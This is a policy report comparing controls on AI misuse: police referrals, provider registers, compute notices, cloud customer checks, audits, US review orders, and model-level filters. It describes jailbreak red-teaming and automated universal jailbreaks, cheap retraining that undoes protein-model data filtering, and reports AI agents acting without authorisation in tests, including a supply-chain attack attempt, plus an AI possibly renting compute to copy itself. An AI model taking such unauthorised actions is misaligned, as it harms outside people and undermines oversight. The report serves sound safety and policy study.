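Suppose a provider's reviewers see three conversations. A student angry about a grade writes that he wants to kill his teacher. A novelist asks how a school shooting would unfold. Another user names a real school and asks about its entrances and how to get a gun, but never mentions a date.

A provider that requires an imminent plan would probably refer none of them. One that can act without knowing the timing would refer the user who named the school. One that acts on any expression of violent intent would also refer the angry student, and a careless reviewer might add the novelist. Lowering the threshold catches more people who will attack someone, but also many more who won't.

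At the hypothetical rates used earlier for monitoring, a provider that reported to the police every flag that remained after one human review would send more than 20,000 reports a week, over half of them about innocent people. The police would have to investigate each one or guess which to ignore, and hundreds of false reports could delay their response to a real threat.

A mistaken report can do lasting harm. The police may question the person reported, search their home or keep a record that affects a later job application. Fear of being reported may also stop people who have frightening thoughts and want help from telling a chatbot, which might have prevented violence by directing them to a crisis service.

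A high threshold protects these people but can miss attackers who reveal little. Many will never tell a chatbot the date of a planned attack, and some will present their plans as fiction. It therefore makes sense to weigh both the severity of the threat and the evidence for it. If a user names a school and looks for a weapon, a provider might refer them to the authorities even without a date, but it might require more evidence before reporting a vague threat of a fistfight.

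The provider can also take steps short of a referral, such as having an expert review the whole account, directing the user to a crisis service, or watching for the user's return after a ban. A ban alone may lose information, because the provider stops seeing what the user writes unless it detects their next account.

Referrals are also slower when the provider has only the user's email address, because the police may need days to identify the user and work out which force should handle the case.

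### Arguments over a legal duty

US law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the clearing house NCMEC when they learn of it. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the third quarter, it made just over two police referrals a day. The reporting duty is workable partly because software can recognise known images and possessing them is itself a crime. A violent conversation, by contrast, is usually legal, and the provider has to predict what the user will do.

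Psychotherapy is a closer comparison. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist can ask questions and observe the patient over months, while a reviewer at an AI company has only the text, often from someone whose real name the company doesn't know.

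Supporters of a duty to report argue that a private company shouldn't decide alone when the public learns of a threat. OpenAI changed its criteria by itself and could change them back. A law could set the same minimum for every provider, including those that never considered the problem, and could protect employees who report in good faith. In *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*, El Shennawy (2026) found that a duty was also popular among readers of the Canadian business publication The Logic, although some doubted that the authorities could handle the reports.

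The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, warns that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also calls reporting a last resort, because a referral comes only once harm is close. It wants more effort to go into safer design.

Penalties could make over-reporting worse. If the law fines a company for each dangerous user it fails to report but not for reporting an innocent one, the company will report almost everyone who might be dangerous. A duty to search for threats would be more intrusive than a duty to report those the company has already found, and it would conflict with services that don't let the provider's staff read users' text. Neither duty would reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

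A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat to someone's life is serious and credible, and it could penalise reckless reports as well as deliberate failure to report. Reports could go first to a specialist body, as child abuse reports go to NCMEC, so that local police don't have to assess chatbot conversations. Canada's disclosure rule requires less of companies, but it would let the public compare their thresholds and see which companies have none.

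## Registration, review and audit of providers

A government needs controls on providers if it wants to know who is developing powerful models, and how carefully, before something goes wrong. Incident reports reach the authorities only afterwards. The table lists five controls on providers, from lightest to strictest.

| Control | What the state learns | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Who offers a system, what it is for and where | Contact the provider and penalise those that fail to register |
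| Notice of a large training run | Who is building a powerful model, often before it is finished | Ask questions and apply stricter rules to the model |
| Outside audit | Whether the company's controls work, if the auditor's findings reach the state | Demand repairs, where a law allows it |
| Review before release | What the model can do, from the state's own tests | Warn the developer and prepare defences |
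| Licence | Whatever the applicant has to prove | Refuse permission, attach conditions or withdraw it later |

### Registers in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to register themselves and the system in an EU database before selling it. Each entry lists the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works and the countries where it is on sale. The public can read most entries, but only the authorities can read those for police and migration systems. The registration duty applies later than the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

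Registration lets a regulator that hears of a faulty recruitment tool quickly find out who made it and where else it is in use. Other parts of the Act let the regulator order a repair or withdrawal. Registering a system does not mean that anyone has approved it.

China's system works like a licence in practice, though it is also called a filing. Under the rules of August 2023, any provider whose public service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. Most chatbots are covered. The provider sends the internet regulator information about its training data, safety measures and test results. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than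 5% of a set it should answer.

The regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can keep a service off the market by not accepting its filing, but companies that build apps on a listed model face a lighter procedure. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content, so listing is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Notice of large training runs

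A register of finished products does not give a government time to prepare for them. The EU therefore requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual additions and multiplications) in training a general-purpose model, or of knowing that they will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model exists.

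The developer may argue that its model is not especially risky, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the model falls under stricter rules on testing, security and incident reporting. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and in serious cases order the provider to restrict or recall it.

The US had a similar duty under President Biden's order of October 2023, which set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also required the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

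The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. It can be measured before anyone knows what the model can do, but a small model distilled from a larger one may be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The duty also depends on developers reporting themselves.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer that does not disclose a training run still needs thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed using the companies that rent out the chips as a second source of information, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced computing power.

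Under the proposal, a cloud company would verify any customer whose use passed a threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then order the company to cut off a customer. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over chip export controls, because nobody can recall a chip once it is abroad, while a cloud company can end access at any time.

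The cloud company already counts chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations, so it would not need to read the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total is about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the one in Biden's order.

If the customer split this work equally among four cloud companies, each would handle fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Splitting a training run is technically awkward but possible, so Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information with each other and with the government. They also suggest that the scheme might have to cover technology companies that train models in their own data centres, since no cloud company would be involved to report them. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that an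 AI system might try to rent computers to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify every foreign customer, including those on free trials, however little computing power they used. Companies would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the names of anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed, and make their foreign resellers do the same. A separate section covered reporting the training of large models that could help with cyberattacks, but left the technical threshold to later guidance.

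The rule would not have applied to accounts whose customers and owners were all American. A student in Brazil would have had to give an address to rent a small server, but cloud providers would not have had to report an American company training a very large model. That scope makes sense for a rule against foreign hackers, but it would have given the government only a partial view of who trains large models.

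The rule has not taken effect, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed. The rule rested partly on Biden's 2023 order, so its section on large models lost much of its legal basis when Trump rescinded that order. The part about identifying customers also rests on an order from January 2021, which the department could still use.

### Outside audits and the White House accord

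The government can learn from a training notice that a model exists, but not whether the company is careful with it. An outside auditor can examine this by reading internal records, interviewing staff and testing whether the safeguards work as the company describes.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Several of them had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

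- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

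The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The schedule has no date for the auditors to finish their work.

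The government gains little information from this arrangement because the auditors report to the company's own board and the accord, as published, gives officials no right to see their findings. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among the signatories.

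Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have committed to give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of the most powerful models by the time they release it and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. If the report looks inadequate, the AI Office can use its legal powers to ask for more.

### The June 2026 order on review before release

In a review before release, officials test the model themselves. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to test, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a broader three-step process.

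A developer first asks the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The developer and the government then choose the partners together, aiming to help organisations such as power companies strengthen their defences.

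Each step is voluntary, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The definition leaves another gap because it depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

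Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about whether the review was truly voluntary. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export rules to restrict Anthropic's models, and it later had OpenAI limit its customers. A developer that refuses a review has to consider what else the government might do. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also unhappy with reviews they saw as inconsistent.

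The process is hard to judge from outside. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the detailed framework, but according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), it had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and avoid review, but this doesn't justify keeping the procedure or the deadlines secret.

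### Licences and the bills before Congress

If a developer needs a licence to release a model, the release has to wait for as long as officials are unconvinced or slow. Under a voluntary review, the developer can release the model when the 30 days are over.

The US has no such licence for AI models, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would bring the country closer to one. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

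- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Even less ambitious bills had moved slowly in the House. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Trump still opposes legislation, although the accord he signed mentions that its measures might eventually become law.

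### What the schemes cost small firms

A common objection is that compliance has fixed costs, which small companies can afford less easily. A company with 20 employees may need much the same legal and auditing work as one with 5,000.

Supporters reply that the duties can depend on size. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, ties its audit and risk assessment requirements to the size of the developer. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, described it as aimed at only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A computing threshold has a similar effect, because few small firms would ever reach it. At $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical training run above would cost $48 million, so a $500,000 audit would add about 1%.

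The reply works less well for broad registers. The EU's database covers recruitment software from small companies as well as large ones, and the proposed cloud rule would have applied to small hosting firms, though it would have let them adapt their checks to their size. Thresholds also go out of date, because more efficient training lets developers build a dangerous model with less computation. A government that lowers the threshold to keep up will bring in smaller firms.

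### Regulatory capture and political favouritism

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules it wants from the people who are supposed to regulate it. AI companies might favour rules that are expensive to follow and so keep out competitors, or weak rules that change little. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

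The accord is open to the same criticism, because each company sets its own internal standards. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. Regulators still need to involve the companies, which know their models best. Egan and Heim, for instance, want the government to design its cloud scheme with industry. It would be reasonable for companies to help develop the tests and for officials to decide what counts as passing.

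Giving officials more power makes favouritism a greater concern. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. These facts don't show that the donation won any favours, and the government restricted OpenAI's model in June as well as Anthropic's. But when the criteria are secret, a company that loses out can't tell whether politics affected the decision.

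The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two remedies for the June order. The NSA currently helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, would assess the models first, and a standards agency would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The reviews would take longer, but the tests could stay classified.

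### Paper compliance

The accord's December deadlines concern whether a company has an auditor, a committee and a written standard, not how well they work, so a company could easily meet them without becoming any safer. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by Semafor, noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor still had no full definition. An auditor can't say much about whether a company monitors the right things until someone defines these areas.

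Supporters of the accord present it as a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team and an auditor who already knows the company would be useful if Congress later made audits compulsory.

What an audit reveals depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80%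 less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories in this group cut their pollution.

Judging whether an AI company's safeguards work is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an AI auditor who wanted to please the client would find it even easier to do so. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. The government could copy the Gujarat design by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

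## How these controls compare with safeguards in the model

Researchers publish tests of model-level safeguards in which they attack the refusal training and the filters, then report how long it took to get through. There are no such published tests of identity checks, vetting and account monitoring, so any comparison has test results for only one of the two kinds of control.

### How hard the safeguards are to bypass

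The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which the institute's staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. They compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

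The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that an attack took five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability, as measured by its score on a science test, and its resistance to attacks. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

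Anthropic reports that the first version of its filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% (*Exstill*, 2026). That version also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A lightweight detector reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second check, which uses more computing power and judges the answer together with the question. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second check, so the detector can be oversensitive without annoying users. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing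 power of an earlier one-stage design.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to make the protected model answer eight questions about such weapons. Nobody found an attack that got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. A Claude model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack on the older filters and to 32% under another.

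These results are good, but they may not last, because the hours of human effort needed to find a jailbreak matter less once software can do the searching. Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

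### What nobody has measured about the other controls

No comparable measurement exists for non-technical controls on AI services. No published test shows how many hours an expert needs to pass a provider's identity check under a false name, or what share of impostors get through vetting. Ban totals omit the people a provider failed to catch. Evidence from real-name rules and banking is useful, but it concerns other services and other crimes.

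The UK institute tests whether AI models can pass simplified know-your-customer checks, as part of assessing whether a model could copy itself across the internet. These tests measure the model's skill, not how well the checks stop people.

A provider could test these controls properly by paying testers to open accounts with borrowed identities, apply for vetted access on behalf of an invented company, or spread a harmless stand-in for a criminal project over many sessions. It would then record the time and cost of the attempts and the share it caught. Deterrence would remain hard to measure, because the provider would have no record of people who never try.

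### The two kinds side by side

Most entries in the right-hand column of this table are therefore inferences from how the controls work.

| Test | Safeguards in the model | Non-technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users | Can catch a dangerous answer | Little effect |
| Unskilled misusers | Strong where the provider has invested in them | Deter people who fear being traced |
| Determined misusers | Delay of minutes to many hours | Make each new account harder to get |
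| State-backed groups | Delay | Weak at sign-up, but monitoring can expose a campaign |
| When they act | Mostly while the model answers | Before access, across sessions and after harm |
| Typical wrong block | A harmless question on a sensitive subject | An honest person without the right document |
| Typical miss | A disguised request | A genuine identity with a hidden purpose |
| Cost to ordinary users | Refusals and weaker answers | Time, privacy and sometimes exclusion |
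| Speed of correction | Days or weeks to retrain a filter | Minutes for a ban, months for a new kind of check |
| Open-weight models | Some safeguards come with the files, but users can remove them | None, unless another company hosts the model |

A safeguard's importance also depends on what the misuser lacks. In biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect that lone actors will gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, but that limited laboratory skills will still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information helps them more. State programmes gain less relative to what they already know, but even a small improvement may matter more in their hands.

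Insiders are a separate problem because a scientist employed at a real laboratory can pass the vetting and then get fewer refusals from the model. Monitoring, or colleagues who notice something odd, would then have to catch any misuse.

### Wrong refusals and the speed of repair

Filters, like the detectors used in monitoring, tend to block more harmless requests when they are set to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they still catch harmful requests that are slightly disguised. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

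At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's biology filter sent one journalist to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic had started with a very broad filter because building a more precise one would have delayed the release.

The same launch also showed that both filters and non-technical controls can limit independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their confidential prompts because of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

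Even a low error rate can affect many people. If a service handled a billion harmless requests a day and wrongly refused 0.05% of them, that would be 500,000 refusals. But each refusal withholds only one answer, and the user can often rephrase the question. Someone who fails an identity check because it doesn't accept their country's ID card may lose access to a capability altogether.

Filters are fairly quick to repair. Within three weeks of the US government's June order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

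The non-technical controls worked less well in that episode, because Anthropic had no nationality check and suspended everyone. A provider can ban a known account in minutes, but it has to build a check like this in advance.

### What a second layer adds

Combining non-technical controls with safeguards in the model should stop more people than either does alone. How many more depends on whether the same people get past both. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

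Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an AI service. The safeguards in the model stop 95% of them, which leaves 50. The provider then adds an identity check that deters 60% of would-be misusers. If the two layers fail independently, the check deters 30 of the remaining 50, leaving 20.

But those 50 got past the model's safeguards because they are skilled and persistent, and such people are also more likely than others to know where to get an account in someone else's name. If the check deters only 20% of them, 40 are left.

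The provider might not notice, because if the check deters 62% of the other 950 people, it deters about 600 of the full 1,000, and its average success rate is still about 60%. To learn what a second layer adds, a provider has to test it on people who can already beat the first.

The overlap could also work in the provider's favour. A security professional with a career to lose, for example, might be able to trick a model but be unwilling to risk their reputation. If the check deterred 80% of the 50, only 10 would be left.

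Suppose one in ten of the people who are stopped or deterred switches to an open-weight model and gets the help they wanted from it.

| Hypothetical case | Left on the service | Succeed with an open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards only | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Check deters 60% of the 50 | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| Check deters 20% of the 50 | 40 | 96 | 136 |
| Check deters 80% of the 50 | 10 | 99 | 109 |

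In the second row, a provider looking only at its own service would conclude that the check had cut misuse by 60%. Across all models, misuse falls by about 19%, and in the third row by only 6%. The check still helps in every row, but much less than the provider would conclude from its own records.

The example also treats the model as stopping 95% of people, whereas tests of filters often report the share of attempts they stop, and a person can try many times. If a filter blocked 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through. If the provider suspended the account after three blocked attempts, the chance would be 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure, but the calculation shows why a filter works better with a rule for suspending accounts. The rule needs an identity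 check, or the suspended user will open another account.

### People who switch to open-weight models

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because nobody has published a measurement of how many blocked users switch to open-weight models. The share probably depends on how good those models are, and they are catching up with closed models in at least one dangerous field, hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

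People who switch also face weaker safeguards: Davies puts open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

For a dangerous capability that open-weight models will soon have, both kinds of control therefore delay misuse more than they permanently prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws if defenders have access and start at once, but it is short for developing a vaccine or passing a law.

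### Biological design models

Some AI models have no way to refuse a request. A protein language model, for example, learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. A scientist enters a string of letters representing amino acids, and the model predicts missing letters or estimates how a mutation would change the protein. The scientist never states a purpose, and an attacker could enter the same string as a vaccine researcher.

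Chan and colleagues argue that refusal training makes no sense for such models, because the models have no notion of intent. Most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model: selecting the training data, screening outputs, restricting access, and locking the weights to make retraining harder. Data selection and locking still change what the model can do, so they belong with the model-level safeguards. Chan and colleagues consider restricting access the most consequential control, because monitoring and output screening depend on it.

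Data selection works up to a point. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of one protein model with and without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

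Retraining on the viral proteins left out of the training data restored the lost ability, and even for the largest model this took at most about $80 of computing time. An attacker would also need suitable data and some expertise, but the safeguard is still too cheap to reverse to replace control over who gets the model files.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controlling who can use these tools. It sorts tools by risk, sets criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and describes how to verify users. Managed access also gives the developer a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

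The proposal comes too late for many tools because they are already open-source. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no sign in the assessment that developers had been more careful with the riskier tools.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, could weaken access controls on the remaining tools. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild three biological tools from published descriptions. Each agent got training data and either the abstract or the full text of the relevant paper. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. One tool was a closed-source program that designs molecules. All four agents matched its published score for producing chemically valid molecules,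 at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. The best agent also beat the released version of a protein design tool on one measure, although it may have memorized some of that tool's public code.

None of the agents clearly succeeded in copying the third and most complex tool. Valid molecules also aren't necessarily useful, so the experiment shows that agents can copy selected functions, not whole products. Even that used to require specialists. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could also help people modify existing tools to get around their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that people who have these tools also need less training to use them, because a general AI agent can choose the right tool and interpret its output.

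Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. A chatbot's refusal can therefore protect the access controls on another company's biological tool. This protection is limited, because two of the agents that accepted the task ran on open-weight models. The researchers suggest looking at controls on data instead, since the agents depended on the training data they were given.

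### Mistakes by honest users and by AI agents

In other cases safety depends on the model. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to convert a dose from one unit to another and the answer is ten times too high. Verifying the nurse's name, employer and professional licence doesn't reduce the danger to the patient. Only a more accurate model, a warning in the answer or a check by a colleague would help. The same goes for someone who asks which cleaning products to combine and doesn't know that some mixtures release poisonous gas.

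AI agents can also do harm that no user wanted. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). An identity check would not have prevented the incident, because the user was a government institute that tests AI. Better training of the model might have prevented it, as might tighter limits on what the agents could reach.

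Security testing is the opposite case, because the model cannot tell whether a tester is legitimate and only a non-technical control can establish that. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The second group, high-risk dual use, includes testing industrial control systems and the exploit writing that the bank's tester asked for. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said it expected to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. The filter substituted for a missing access control, so it also blocked honest testers.

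### Acting on the model or on its surroundings

People who favour acting on the model can argue that removing a dangerous ability protects every product built on the model, including those whose users the provider has no contact with. The change also works before anyone has been harmed. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whoever asks for them, so removing the ability to produce them blocks no legitimate use.

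An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that companies and safety institutes concentrate on models because that suits engineers, while harm arises from how people, organisations and technology interact. It uses Hurricane Katrina to illustrate how fixing the most visible component may leave much of the danger in place. After the levees around New Orleans failed, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion, but run-down public services had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people.

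The essay therefore recommends that policymakers start from a specific harm, map everything that contributes to it, and then decide where to act. The best place might be the model, or it might be staff training or a procedure at the organisation that uses it. The essay also recommends involving outside experts, because AI companies often know little about the settings where the harm occurs. Some changes to models do help, according to the essay, including removing harmful data from the training sets of open-weight models.

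This criticism also applies to many non-technical controls. When a provider checks passports and bans accounts, it still decides which risks matter, and it has the same blind spots. Identity checks shift attention from the model to the user, but not as far as the wider surroundings discussed in the essay.

Controls that target the harm itself can also work against people who use open-weight models. A bank that holds back a suspicious transfer protects the victim of a romance scam whichever model wrote the messages, and repairing a security flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it. But this approach requires many organisations to act, some of them short of money and staff, whereas a provider can change one model by itself.

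In biology, the obvious place to act is the order for DNA. A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and many researchers order their DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can check both the customer and the sequence, even if the design came from a model without safeguards. Chan and colleagues recommend both checks, because screening for similarity to known threats can miss sequences that AI has redesigned, though updated tools already catch more of these. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA without a supplier to check the order, so Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines.

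## Which controls risk catalogues list

A company can start from a risk catalogue instead of inventing its own list of controls for its AI service. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) recommends using a catalogue as a checklist, because safety engineers who check each item are less likely to overlook a risk.

A catalogue also helps outsiders hold a company accountable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to list every control and give a written reason for including it or leaving it out. If such a list contains identity checks, a company that doesn't do them has to explain why.

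Without a shared list of controls, companies' statements about them are hard to interpret. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely linked it to a particular risk. If a company says only that it "monitors its AI", outsiders can't tell whether it is looking for fraud, biased answers or hackers.

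### How an entry gets into a catalogue

Governments, standards bodies, universities and non-profits compile risk catalogues. Many start with a literature review, which is fairly quick but finds only controls that someone has already proposed. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) started instead from responses to real incidents and added four categories and nine subcategories to an existing catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

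Other catalogues rely more on expert judgement. More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, along with senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to adopt. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose practices appear in the report.

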